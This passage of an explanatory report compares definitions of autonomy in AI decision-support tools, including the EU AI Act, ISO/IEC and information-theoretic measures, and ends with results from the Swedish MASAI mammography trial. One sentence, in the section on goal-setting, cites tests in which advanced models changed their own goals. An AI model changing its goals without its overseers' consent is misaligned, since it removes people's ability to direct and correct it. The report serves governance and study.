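# Defining and measuring autonomy in AI decision-support systems

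## AI decision support and its basic terms

A decision-support system is software whose output informs, recommends or prepares a decision that a person or organisation is accountable for. Hospitals use these systems to find disease on scans and suggest drug doses, banks use them to assess loan applications, and employers use them to sort job candidates. Some follow rules written by experts. Others use artificial intelligence (AI), usually machine learning, in which a program learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, lists intelligent decision-support systems among the usual applications of AI in its explainer *What is AI?*

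Designers, buyers and regulators often want to know how autonomous an AI decision-support system is. "Autonomy" can refer to how precisely people specified the system's outputs, how far it runs without an operator, or how much it determines the final decision. A system can be highly autonomous in one sense and barely autonomous in another, so a hospital or bank learns little from a single overall rating.

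In this report, the designer is the person or organisation that builds the system and chooses its data, objective and limits. The operator uses or supervises the system while it runs, such as a radiologist, loan officer or recruiter.

### From prediction to action

A prediction uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. A recommendation suggests what to do about it. A decision is the choice of what to do, and an action carries out that choice.

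| | Medicine | Credit | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 80% chance that this scan shows a stroke | 12% chance that this applicant will default | This candidate would probably stay two years |
| Recommendation | Call the stroke team | Offer a smaller loan | Invite the candidate to interview |
| Decision | The doctor chooses to call the team | The loan officer approves the smaller loan | The recruiter chooses to invite the candidate |
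| Action | The doctor makes the call | The bank pays out the money | The employer sends the invitation |

The same output can move to a lower row of this table without any change to the software. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the name of a candidate to hire counts as a recommendation if people evaluate it, and as a decision if an employer applies it automatically. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, distinguishes decision support, where people make every decision based on the output, from automated credit lending, where people can override the result afterwards. Even a prediction can become a decision. If a bank refuses every applicant whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, an estimate of 12% is enough to determine the refusal.

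The Commission treats an automated decision as one that already produces its outcome. In a hospital, it is useful to distinguish a decision from the action that follows. For example, if a doctor decides on a dose at noon and a nurse gives it at 12:30, somebody can still stop it in between.

### How a system comes to its outputs

The most direct way to specify an output is to write the rule down. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the traditional treatment of severe sepsis, which is organ failure caused by infection, in steps almost precise enough to program. The doctor sets a target for mean arterial blood pressure, traditionally above 65 mmHg, and gives intravenous fluid until it brings no further improvement, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. If the patient is still in shock, the doctor starts vasopressors, which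 are drugs that raise blood pressure. A person would have specified everything about dosing in software that followed these steps.

Supervised learning uses examples instead of written rules. A program receives past cases, each with a label that counts as the correct answer, and learns to predict the label of a new case. In the Commission's example of a spam filter, people mark thousands of emails as "spam" or "not spam", and the filter learns the patterns that separate them.

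An expert label is a human expert's answer to a past case, such as a radiologist's note that a scan shows a stroke. An outcome label records what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Some tasks can use either kind. The designer of a hiring tool could train it on which applicants recruiters chose to interview, or on which new hires were still in the job two years later, and the two versions would probably rank the same applicants differently.

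Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The program learns to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over time, where a reward is a number that scores the result of an action. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. A robot arm, another of the Commission's examples, can learn to grasp objects by trial and error. Its designer might set a reward of 1 for each object it lifts and 0 for each one it drops. In symbols, a policy is a function π that gives an action *a* = π(*s*) for each situation *s*. Training searches for the π with the highest expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, where *r*₁ is the reward after the first action and *r*ₙ is the reward after the last.

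The sum matters because each action changes the situation in which the next takes place. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the typical supervised tool in medicine, which makes a single judgement about a patient's health. The paper adds that reinforcement learning tries to find a better strategy from clinicians' imperfect examples, rather than only reproducing what they did.

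Researchers apply both approaches to sepsis. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* covers models that forecast how much fluid a patient will need and models that learn a policy for giving it. A policy proposes a treatment, whereas a forecast leaves the doctor to work one out. The model in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* uses such a policy during surgery, recommending doses of fluid and vasopressor to prevent low blood pressure and lower the risk of kidney injury afterwards.

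A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then write text and answer questions. A doctor might use one to summarise forty pages of notes before a ward round. These methods overlap in practice. For example, designers often refine language models by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of the answers as the reward.

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A hospital could ask an agent to arrange a follow-up scan, and the agent would look up the patient's record, find a free slot, book it and write to the patient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) define agents similarly, but also include "little to no human oversight" in the definition. Oversight can differ between two hospitals that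 run identical software, which is a good reason to measure it separately. Older work on reinforcement learning uses "agent" more broadly, for any program that chooses actions to collect reward, whether or not it has tools.

### Two invented hospital tools

Two invented tools show how these terms fit together. Neither exists, though both have close relatives that do.

The scan reader flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Its designer trained it by supervised learning on past scans that a radiologist had labelled "stroke" or "no stroke". The hospital's scanner sends it 1,000 scans a month. A doctor looks at every scan, whether or not the scan reader flags it, and makes the final decision. Festor and colleagues mention real systems of this type, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved to detect strokes on brain scans and alert physicians automatically.

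The dose adviser recommends treatment for sepsis. Every four hours it takes the latest measurements from a patient's electronic record and proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor, and a doctor makes the final decision on every dose. Its designer trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of past patients, without labelling any past dose as correct. The reward was 1 for a patient who was still alive after 90 days and 0 for a patient who had died, so the policy with the highest average reward is the one with the highest expected survival. The dose adviser handles 1,000 cases a month, where a case means one patient in one four-hour window. A patient who stays for a month accounts for about 180 cases, so five or six patients under treatment at any time are enough to reach that total.

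Researchers at Imperial College London developed its real counterpart, the AI Clinician. According to Habli and colleagues, it analyses 48 features of a patient's record and recommends doses in broad bands for each four-hour window, without aiming for a particular blood pressure. In 2020 its developers were still evaluating it on past records, without acting on its advice. One reason Habli and colleagues give for keeping a doctor in charge is that the electronic record leaves out some of the fluid a patient loses, for example through the skin and breath. The software could therefore suggest more fluid even when any clinician at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged.

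### Three separate questions

Underspecification is the extent to which a system reaches its objective without people having stated how. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) and *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, both use the term in this sense. Operational independence is the extent to which a system runs without an operator's intervention or monitoring. *INSYTE* describes underspecification as upstream freedom from the engineer and operational independence as downstream freedom from the operator.

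Influence is how much a system's output changes the final decision from the unaided decision, which is the one the same person makes, or would have made, without seeing the output. A doctor who reads a system's recommended dose and orders it may have followed the advice, or may have already had that dose in mind. The system influenced the decision only in the first case.

The two hypothetical tools are similar in operational independence. Each produces its output without anyone steering it, and nothing happens to the patient until a doctor decides. They differ in underspecification. Radiologists labeled every scan in the scan reader's training with the right answer, though nobody specified which patterns of light and dark indicate a stroke. The dose adviser's developers specified only that patients should survive, and left the training to determine which doses achieve this.

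A tool's influence depends on the workplace where it is used, so neither of these findings settles how much it has, and inspecting the code wouldn't either. Suppose two hospitals install the same dose adviser. In one, doctors see the recommended dose before forming a view, and in 300 of 1,000 cases they order something other than what they would have chosen alone. In the other, doctors write their own order before seeing the recommendation, and they then change 10 of 1,000 orders. The tool's influence is 30% in the first hospital and 1% in the second, although the software, its training and the way it runs are identical.

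The opposite combination is also possible. A bank could program a single rule, "refuse any applicant with an income below this amount", and let the system send out refusals overnight. The system would have no underspecification, because a person wrote the whole rule, but it would have almost complete operational independence and influence. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that many factory robots work for long stretches without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. They find that the word "autonomy" is used for distinct phenomena, and definitions in the literature support this. Festor and colleagues tie the word to the lack of a precise human specification, while Porter and colleagues reserve it for independence from human control in operation.

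### Who needs the answers

Designers need the three questions before the system is finished. The Commission advises providers to consider the level of autonomy when they plan human oversight and measures against risk, and the questions make that advice more specific. The designer of the scan reader can check its flags against new readings by radiologists. The designer of the dose adviser has no comparable reference, because medicine has no established "gold standard" for treating sepsis, as Festor and colleagues point out. That designer has to plan another kind of test and allow time for it.

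Hospitals, banks and employers use the answers to decide whether to buy a system, how to fit it into the working day and how many people to assign to it. If a doctor spends three minutes on each of the dose adviser's 1,000 monthly cases, the hospital needs 50 hours of doctors' time a month. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for clinicians, who get little from the tool if they work out their own view of every case but give up much of their control over the treatment if they accept its advice blindly. A hospital that knows how much influence the tool has can at least tell which of these its own staff tend to do.

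Regulators have to decide which systems to scrutinize. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software functions fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One criterion is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

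The people affected by a decision rarely see the system. Habli and colleagues think it reasonable for a patient to want to know why a doctor followed a recommendation that the doctor could neither fully control nor fully understand. A rejected loan applicant can use the same kind of information to decide where to direct a complaint. If no employee looked at the application, the applicant can ask for one to do so. If a loan officer looked at it but just repeated the software's score, a second look by the same officer will probably not help, and the applicant does better to challenge the score and the data behind it.

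## Choosing a definition of autonomy

Most definitions of autonomy describe freedom from something, but they differ on what that something is. A hospital that asks a supplier how autonomous a tool is may therefore get a truthful answer based on a different definition from its own.

A very simple tool helps distinguish the definitions. Suppose the hospital also has a software dosing chart. A nurse types in the patient's weight and blood pressure, and the program looks up the vasopressor dose in a table that a committee of doctors wrote. The program learned nothing from data and can display only the doses in that table.

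### Freedom from the operator

The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated a task to it. Porter and colleagues define it as the capacity to accomplish objectives "independently of human operational control", which covers a system's use but not its learning. The scan reader learned from radiologists' labels and the dose adviser had no such labels, so the dose adviser is somewhat more autonomous under the OECD's definition, even though both tools run in much the same way on the ward.

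These definitions suit questions about staffing and supervision, but they are a poor guide to how sophisticated a system is. For example, once the nurse has typed in the numbers, the dosing chart needs no more help from a person than the dose adviser does.

Definitions of autonomy can also include conditions that have nothing to do with the operator. The EU's machinery rules call mobile machinery autonomous if it has a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt's *autonomous systems*, an encyclopedia-style entry from a Bavarian research institute, objects that a machine would then lose its autonomy as soon as one of those functions failed. It would be more natural to say that the machine was no longer safe. A driverless tractor with a broken obstacle sensor still has no driver, and a system that recommends doses is no less autonomous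 when its recommendations are bad.

### Freedom from exact instructions

Festor and colleagues argue that autonomy arises when a system does not work directly to a precisely defined human specification. They contrast this with prototype machines that control sedation during surgery. An anaesthetist specifies how much of the drug should be in a part of the patient's body, and the machine adjusts the flow by itself to reach that amount. The dose adviser has no such target, because its only goal is the patient's survival.

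The same paper also ranks clinical systems by how closely a person watches them. In that ranking, a system that acts without continuous monitoring has what "most people would call true" autonomy. This sense defines autonomy as freedom from the operator, so anyone who quotes the paper has to state which of its two senses they mean.

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) uses a definition close to the specification sense. The resolution asked the Commission to propose a law on harm caused by AI and attached a draft. The draft calls an AI system autonomous if it uses predetermined instructions "without being limited to such instructions", even though its given goal and its developer's design choices still constrain it. The dosing chart doesn't meet this definition because it only follows its table. The scan reader and the dose adviser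 do meet it on a natural reading, since nobody wrote the rules that lead from a scan to a flag or from a patient's record to a dose.

The draft's wording reflects the European Parliament's concern that autonomy, together with opacity and connectivity, could make it very hard to trace a harmful action to a specific human input or design decision. A patient harmed by the dosing chart could point to the wrong row in the table, but the dose adviser has no such row. The draft therefore placed liability on whoever controls the risk from the system and barred the defence that the system's autonomous activity caused the harm.

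### The threshold in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system in part as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission explains this phrase in paragraphs 14 to 21 of its 2025 guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Paragraph 14 quotes the preamble of the Act, which describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to run without human intervention. Paragraph 15 links autonomy to inference, a system's capacity to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations from its input. Paragraph 16 describes a range from systems in which people operate every function by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. Paragraph 17 sets the threshold for autonomy next to the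 manual end, excluding only systems that work solely with full manual involvement and intervention. It also counts indirect control as human involvement, such as automated controls through which people delegate or supervise.

The example in paragraph 18 shows how low the threshold is. A system that needs a person to enter its inputs still has some independence if it then generates an output that nobody controlled manually or "explicitly and exactly specified". The scan reader qualifies because nobody specified its output for each new scan. It would qualify even if a technician had to upload each scan by hand and a doctor checked every result. The dose adviser qualifies for the same reason. An expert system, a program that draws conclusions from knowledge supplied by human experts, also qualifies under paragraph 18 if it produces its recommendation on its own.

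Under paragraph 19, this part of the definition does not depend on the designer's choice of technique. Paragraph 20 makes autonomy a necessary condition for being an AI system and requires "some reasonable degree" of independence. Paragraph 21 adds that systems needing little or no human intervention can bring additional risks in certain high-risk uses.

This definition sets a threshold for autonomy but doesn't measure its degree. A dose adviser that displays a suggestion meets the threshold, and so does one that controls the infusion pump all night. Under paragraph 21, providers should consider the level of autonomy, but the paragraph includes no method for determining it. The threshold also combines manual control and exact specification, which can vary separately because the first concerns the operator and the second mainly concerns the designer.

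Autonomy alone does not separate AI from other software. Under paragraph 18, a lawyer could argue that the dosing chart is autonomous because the nurse does not control the dose that appears, or that it is not because the committee specified that dose exactly. Later paragraphs settle the case by excluding basic data processing, which includes software that follows fixed human-written rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Such software falls outside the definition because it does not infer. However, a system does not have to keep learning in use, so a scan reader still qualifies if its designer stopped its learning before installation.

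Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission describes predictions as the outputs that require the least human involvement, but describes decisions as fully automated, with no human intervention. These statements are compatible if the first is about producing the output and the second is about what happens afterwards. A buyer who took "least human involvement" to mean "most autonomous" would wrongly rank the scan reader above a bank's system that refuses loans by itself.

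### Freedom to set goals

The strictest definition is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a technical standard from two international bodies. It defines an autonomous system as one that can change its goal or its "intended domain of use" without outside intervention, control or supervision. Neither the scan reader nor the dose adviser meets this definition. The scan reader cannot start assessing chest scans unless someone changes its settings, and the dose adviser cannot change its goal from survival to a shorter hospital stay.

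The standard calls the opposite of autonomy "heteronomy", which means operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. It uses a separate word, "automation", for functioning without human intervention under specified conditions. It describes AI systems as having varying levels of automation, whereas the AI Act describes them as having varying levels of autonomy. A supplier could therefore correctly call the dose adviser autonomous in its AI Act paperwork and not autonomous under ISO/IEC.

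Philosophers also connect autonomy with goals. As Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, the Greek root means giving oneself the law, and in philosophy autonomy is the ability to decide the goal of one's action. Accounts differ on what else autonomy requires. Procedural accounts require only that people act on desires they want to have. Substantive accounts also require the right values or valid norms, and Kant's version requires acting on universal moral principles rather than desire. It is hard to see what would correspond to any of these requirements in the dose adviser, whose designer wrote its reward.

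Adewumi and colleagues adopt Zeigler's 1990 scheme, which runs from achieving set objectives, through adapting to changes in the environment, to developing one's own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous only if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The OECD holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a person, although some systems develop implicit sub-objectives. The three hospital tools do not meet the strict definition, but it is still worth checking whether an agent does, because Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which advanced models changed their goals.

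### Autonomous from whom, and in what respect

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treated autonomy as a relation in which one party is autonomous from another in a particular respect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise ties an agent's autonomy to external direction or control. That control usually comes from a principal, here meaning a person or group that directs the system, but it can come from another AI system. Feminist philosophers use "relational autonomy" for the related idea that people's autonomy exists within personal relationships and mutual dependence.

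On a relational account, the dose adviser is autonomous from the doctor in calculating a dose but not in giving it. It is autonomous from its designer in which dose it recommends for a particular patient, but not in what counts as success. It has no autonomy from the electronic record, so if a nurse enters a blood pressure of 56 as 65, the advice may be wrong.

Applying a relational definition takes more work than giving a single rating, but it can catch changes that the other definitions miss. Suppose the hospital replaces the approving doctor with a second AI system that checks every dose. By the OECD's standard of human involvement, the dose adviser has become much more autonomous. In relational terms, an automated supervisor has replaced its human one, and the hospital now has to ask who supervises the second system.

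### A mathematical definition

Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost proposed a numerical measure in *Autonomy* (2008). It captures how far a system's own past determines its next state, once the influence of its environment has been taken out. The measure uses entropy, written *H*, which is the average uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has 0. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the system at time *t* and *E*ₜ the state of its environment. In the form given by Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, the measure is

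*A*ₘ = *H*(*S*ₜ | *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ) − *H*(*S*ₜ | *S*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty about the system's state for someone who knows the last *m* states of the environment. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that remains when that person also knows the system's previous state.

In a toy example, an adviser can output only "raise" or "hold". The patient's blood pressure is equally likely to be low or normal at each step, regardless of what happened before, and the first output is random. With *m* = 1, three possible rules score as follows.

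| Rule | Uncertainty given the pressure | Uncertainty given the pressure and the last output | *A*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise if the pressure is low, hold if it is normal | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Alternate between raise and hold, whatever the pressure | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Change the last output if the pressure is low, repeat it if normal | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The only rule here that a doctor might consider treatment scores zero, while a timer that ignores the patient gets the highest possible score. This scoring suits a biologist who wants to know how far an organism determines its own states, but not a hospital deciding how closely to supervise a tool.

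The rule that changes or repeats the last output is also hard to score, because the pressure and the last output together determine the next output, but neither gives any information about it alone. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives this pattern, known in logic as exclusive-or, as a standard example of a joint effect. A simpler measure, which leaves out the environment and counts only the information that one state of the system gives about the next, scores this rule at 0 bits instead of 1. Bertschinger and his co-authors recommend the simpler measure for a system with full control over its environment, and *A*ₘ for one that cannot influence its environment. They acknowledge that joint effects remain a problem, because neither the system nor its environment causes them alone.

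The real dose adviser would be even harder to score. It calculates each recommendation from the latest measurements, without using its previous recommendation. If the log contains all those measurements and nothing in the policy is random, *A*ₘ is exactly zero. The dosing chart and the scan reader get zero for the same reason. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also titled *Autonomy*, notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. A designer could therefore raise the score by making the policy depend on the last dose, without loosening the doctor's control. An incomplete log could also raise the score. For example, if the hospital recorded only blood pressure, unrecorded measurements that persist from one four-hour window to the next would make the system's past look informative.

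The doses also affect the patient, whose new measurements then affect the next recommendation. *Autonomy* offers a causal version of the measure for such cases when the interaction structure is known. Albantakis explains that causal measures rely on interventions, in which a researcher puts the system into its possible states and records what follows. Researchers can easily do this with a simulated automaton, but on a ward it could mean recommending arbitrary doses to people with sepsis.

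Even the ordinary version would need far more data than a hospital has. If each of the AI Clinician's 48 features had only two possible values, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, but the dose adviser handles only 1,000 cases a month. An analyst would have to group patients coarsely, and the score would depend on the grouping. It would also depend on the setting because, as Albantakis points out, such values reflect the task environment and are not intrinsic to the system.

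The analyst must also decide where the system ends. If the approving doctor counts as part of the system, the analyst is measuring the autonomy of the doctor and the tool together. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) notes that measures based on correlations over time are limited in how well they distinguish a system from its environment. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) offers a more practical alternative, which uses regression to test whether a variable's own past improves predictions of its future beyond what external variables provide. This alternative still measures dependence on the past, so it does not measure how independent the tool is of the doctor.

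### Three tools under each definition

The table applies each definition to the tools as the hospital uses them now.

| Definition | Dosing chart | Scan reader | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the operator (OECD, Porter and colleagues) | Partly: a nurse enters the values | Yes, up to the flag | Yes, up to the recommendation |
| Passes the autonomy threshold in the AI Act (Commission) | Arguable, but not an AI system in any case | Yes | Yes |
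| Has no precise human specification (Festor and colleagues) | No | Partly: experts gave the answers but not the rule | Yes |
| Goes beyond predetermined instructions (European Parliament) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can change its own goal or domain of use (ISO/IEC) | No | No | No |
| Autonomous from whom, and in what (relational) | From the nurse, in looking up the dose | From the designer, in which image patterns matter | From the designer, in which dose to recommend |
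| Own past determines its next state (*Autonomy*) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the specification row puts the three tools in a clear order. The relational entries are examples, and a full account of any tool would need several more.

### The machine or the arrangement

Most of these definitions treat autonomy as something a machine has. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised this view in a 2012 report on military systems, as did Bradshaw and colleagues in a 2013 article on myths about autonomous systems. They argued that autonomy is a property of how people and a machine share work in a particular situation. A machine that needs no help with one task may need constant help with another, so a rating of the machine alone has no definite meaning.

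For example, a doctor on one ward approves every dose the dose adviser recommends. On another ward, staff connect the same software to infusion pumps, and a doctor reads a summary each morning. An autonomy rating from the first ward would mislead anyone working on the second. Festor and colleagues accept much of this, since they hold that a system's level of autonomy can be assessed only in relation to its environment and tasks.

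A good reply is that a designer can still set autonomy deliberately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and treats autonomy and agency as separate levers for governing agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, reports a similar argument that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. The dose adviser's designer could make the software withhold every order until a doctor signs it, or let it control the pump directly, and the software's policy would recommend the same doses either way.

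The reply shows that autonomy is partly a design choice for which somebody can be held responsible, but it does not remove the objection. Requiring a signature guarantees only that a doctor signs, not that the doctor checks the order. Near the end of a night shift, a doctor with 40 orders waiting might sign them all in two minutes. The designer limits what the system can do without a person, but the staff and their workload determine how much is checked. A useful description of a system's autonomy therefore specifies the ward, the task and the people on duty as well as the software's settings. It may need revising when the hospital changes its night rota, even if the software has not been updated.

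### Choosing by purpose

The best definition is the one that, when applied, could change the decision at hand. A hospital planning its night shifts needs to know which steps run without an operator and for how long. A designer planning tests, or a lawyer tracing the cause of a harm, needs to know how precisely people specified the outputs. A supplier checking whether the AI Act covers a product has to use the Act's own definition, including the parts that do not concern autonomy. The goal-setting definition matters to a buyer worried that an agent could change its own task. The relational definition is the most useful for a contract between a hospital and a supplier because it specifies who controls each step. The information-theoretic measure is best kept for simulations in which researchers can observe and reset every state.

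It also helps to try a definition on the systems under comparison before adopting it. Suppose the hospital can afford an independent test of only one system, the scan reader or the dose adviser. Both meet the AI Act's threshold and neither meets the ISO/IEC definition, so those two definitions don't help it choose. The systems do differ in the specification sense, which is a reason to test the dose adviser, because its designer had no correct doses to compare it with. The hospital should then record the finding in words that make the sense clear, such as "Nobody specified which doses this tool should recommend, and a doctor must approve each one."

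## Mapping which parts of a decision the system makes or shapes

The statement that a doctor must approve each recommended dose describes only the end of the process. By then, the software has already selected measurements, interpreted them and narrowed many possible doses to one. A hospital has to go through the decision step by step to find out what its doctors still decide.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of making and carrying out a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it to reach an assessment such as a diagnosis, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. For example, a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to a physician. According to Porter and colleagues, the model was meant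 to help designers choose how much to automate each stage. SESAR, a European air traffic programme, later gave each stage its own numbered levels.

The four stages do not exactly match prediction, recommendation, decision and action. A prediction comes from the analysis stage, but a recommendation and a decision both belong to the stage where an action is selected. A table of stages therefore has to record who proposes the action as well as who chooses it.

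### The two hospital tools, stage by stage

| Stage | Scan reader | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | The scanner sends images to the software, and the doctor looks at the same images | Staff and monitors fill the electronic record, and the software reads it every four hours; the doctor can also examine the patient |
| Analyse it | The software assesses whether the scan shows a stroke, and so does the doctor | The software displays no assessment; the doctor forms one |
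| Select an action | The doctor decides whether to call the stroke team | The software proposes doses and the doctor chooses |
| Carry it out | The doctor makes the call | A nurse gives the doses |

The main difference is in the third row. Both systems give an assessment, but only the dose adviser proposes what to do.

The dose adviser's entry for analysis is also unusual, because its policy goes directly from measurements to doses. The screen shows only a dose, not a statement such as "this patient is short of fluid" that a doctor could check at the bedside. With the scan reader, the doctor can look at the same image and check whether it shows a stroke.

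The best way to fill in the table is to watch real cases, because a manual describes what the doctor can do, which may differ from what the doctor does on a night shift. Where a cell lists both a person and the software, the order in which they act also matters, because a doctor who has already seen the software's flag may read the scan differently.

### Shaping a decision that a person makes

A system can steer a stage even when a person performs it, most powerfully by choosing which cases the person sees. MRI finds more breast tumours than mammography but takes more resources, so health services cannot offer it to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out a high-risk group among women whose mammograms had looked normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026)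 reports that the women in this group who had an MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than the rest of the group. The AI's selection also determined which women could not get an MRI through the trial.

Software can also add cases to those that radiologists select for discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any examination with an AI score above a preset threshold then went to a meeting of radiologists for discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

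Once a case has arrived, what the screen shows affects the decision. If the dose adviser displays only a dose, a doctor has to open another page to notice that the patient has already had four litres of fluid. The order of a list can also affect what people notice. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter reads from the top until 20 interview slots are full. The recruiter makes all 20 choices but never considers the applicant ranked 150th.

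A default is the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. For example, an order form could open with the recommended dose filled in, so that accepting it takes one click but changing it requires typing a new dose and a reason. Timing also matters, because a warning about a dose is far more useful before the doctor has signed the order than after the nurse has prepared the drug.

### Choosing a cut-off

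A system that sorts cases or raises alarms also needs a cut-off. Suppose the scan reader estimates the chance that each scan shows a stroke and flags every scan at or above the cut-off. Of the month's 1,000 scans, 50 show a stroke. The hospital is comparing cut-offs of 10% and 50%. The results below are invented.

| | Cut-off at 10% | Cut-off at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes flagged | 48 | 40 |
| Strokes missed | 2 | 10 |
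| False alarms | 57 | 19 |
| Scans flagged in total | 105 | 59 |

The lower cut-off catches eight more strokes and produces 38 more false alarms. Let *M* be the harm from a missed stroke and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The total harm is 2*M* + 57*F* at the lower cut-off and 10*M* + 19*F* at the higher one, so the lower cut-off is better when 8*M* > 38*F*, that is, when a missed stroke is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

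Most doctors would probably put the ratio much higher than that, since an untreated stroke can disable someone for life. But the calculation holds only if doctors keep paying attention to the flags. At the lower cut-off, more than half of the flags are false, and staff who get used to false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

Choosing between a cut-off of 10% and one of 50% is a judgement about harm, and nobody can make it from the training scans. An engineer at the supplier may have made it by setting a default before the hospital bought the tool. The hospital should find out who chose the cut-off, why, and who is allowed to change it.

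How much the cut-off matters also depends on what people do with unflagged scans. In this hospital a doctor looks at every scan, so a stroke that the software misses may still be caught. If doctors opened only the flagged scans to save time, the higher cut-off would leave ten patients a month with strokes that no doctor had looked for. The cut-off would then determine the final decision for every unflagged patient, even though the software had not changed.

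### Mammography screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a milder version of this arrangement, in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

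Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The radiologists also found more cancers with AI support, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. Interval cancers are those found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

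The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it passed because the interval's upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) both report a 12% reduction. This correctly describes the counts, 82 and 93, but chance could account for the difference.

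The evidence on sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. However, ecancer's raw counts make the benefit harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 compared with 262), but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, and others might never have caused harm, in which case detecting them was overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

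Of the four stages, the AI contributed to analysis. At least one radiologist read every image, and the software could not diagnose anyone. But it determined whether a second radiologist read the image, which would be easy to overlook in a table that listed only medical decisions. The trial tested the scores and marks together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. It used one AI system and one type of mammography device, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

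A software update can change which women get a second reading, even if the clinic still has two radiologists read every examination with the top score of 10. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared this version with version 2.1 on past examinations. Version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, and version 1.7 to 87.1%.

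### Checks during consultations in Kenya

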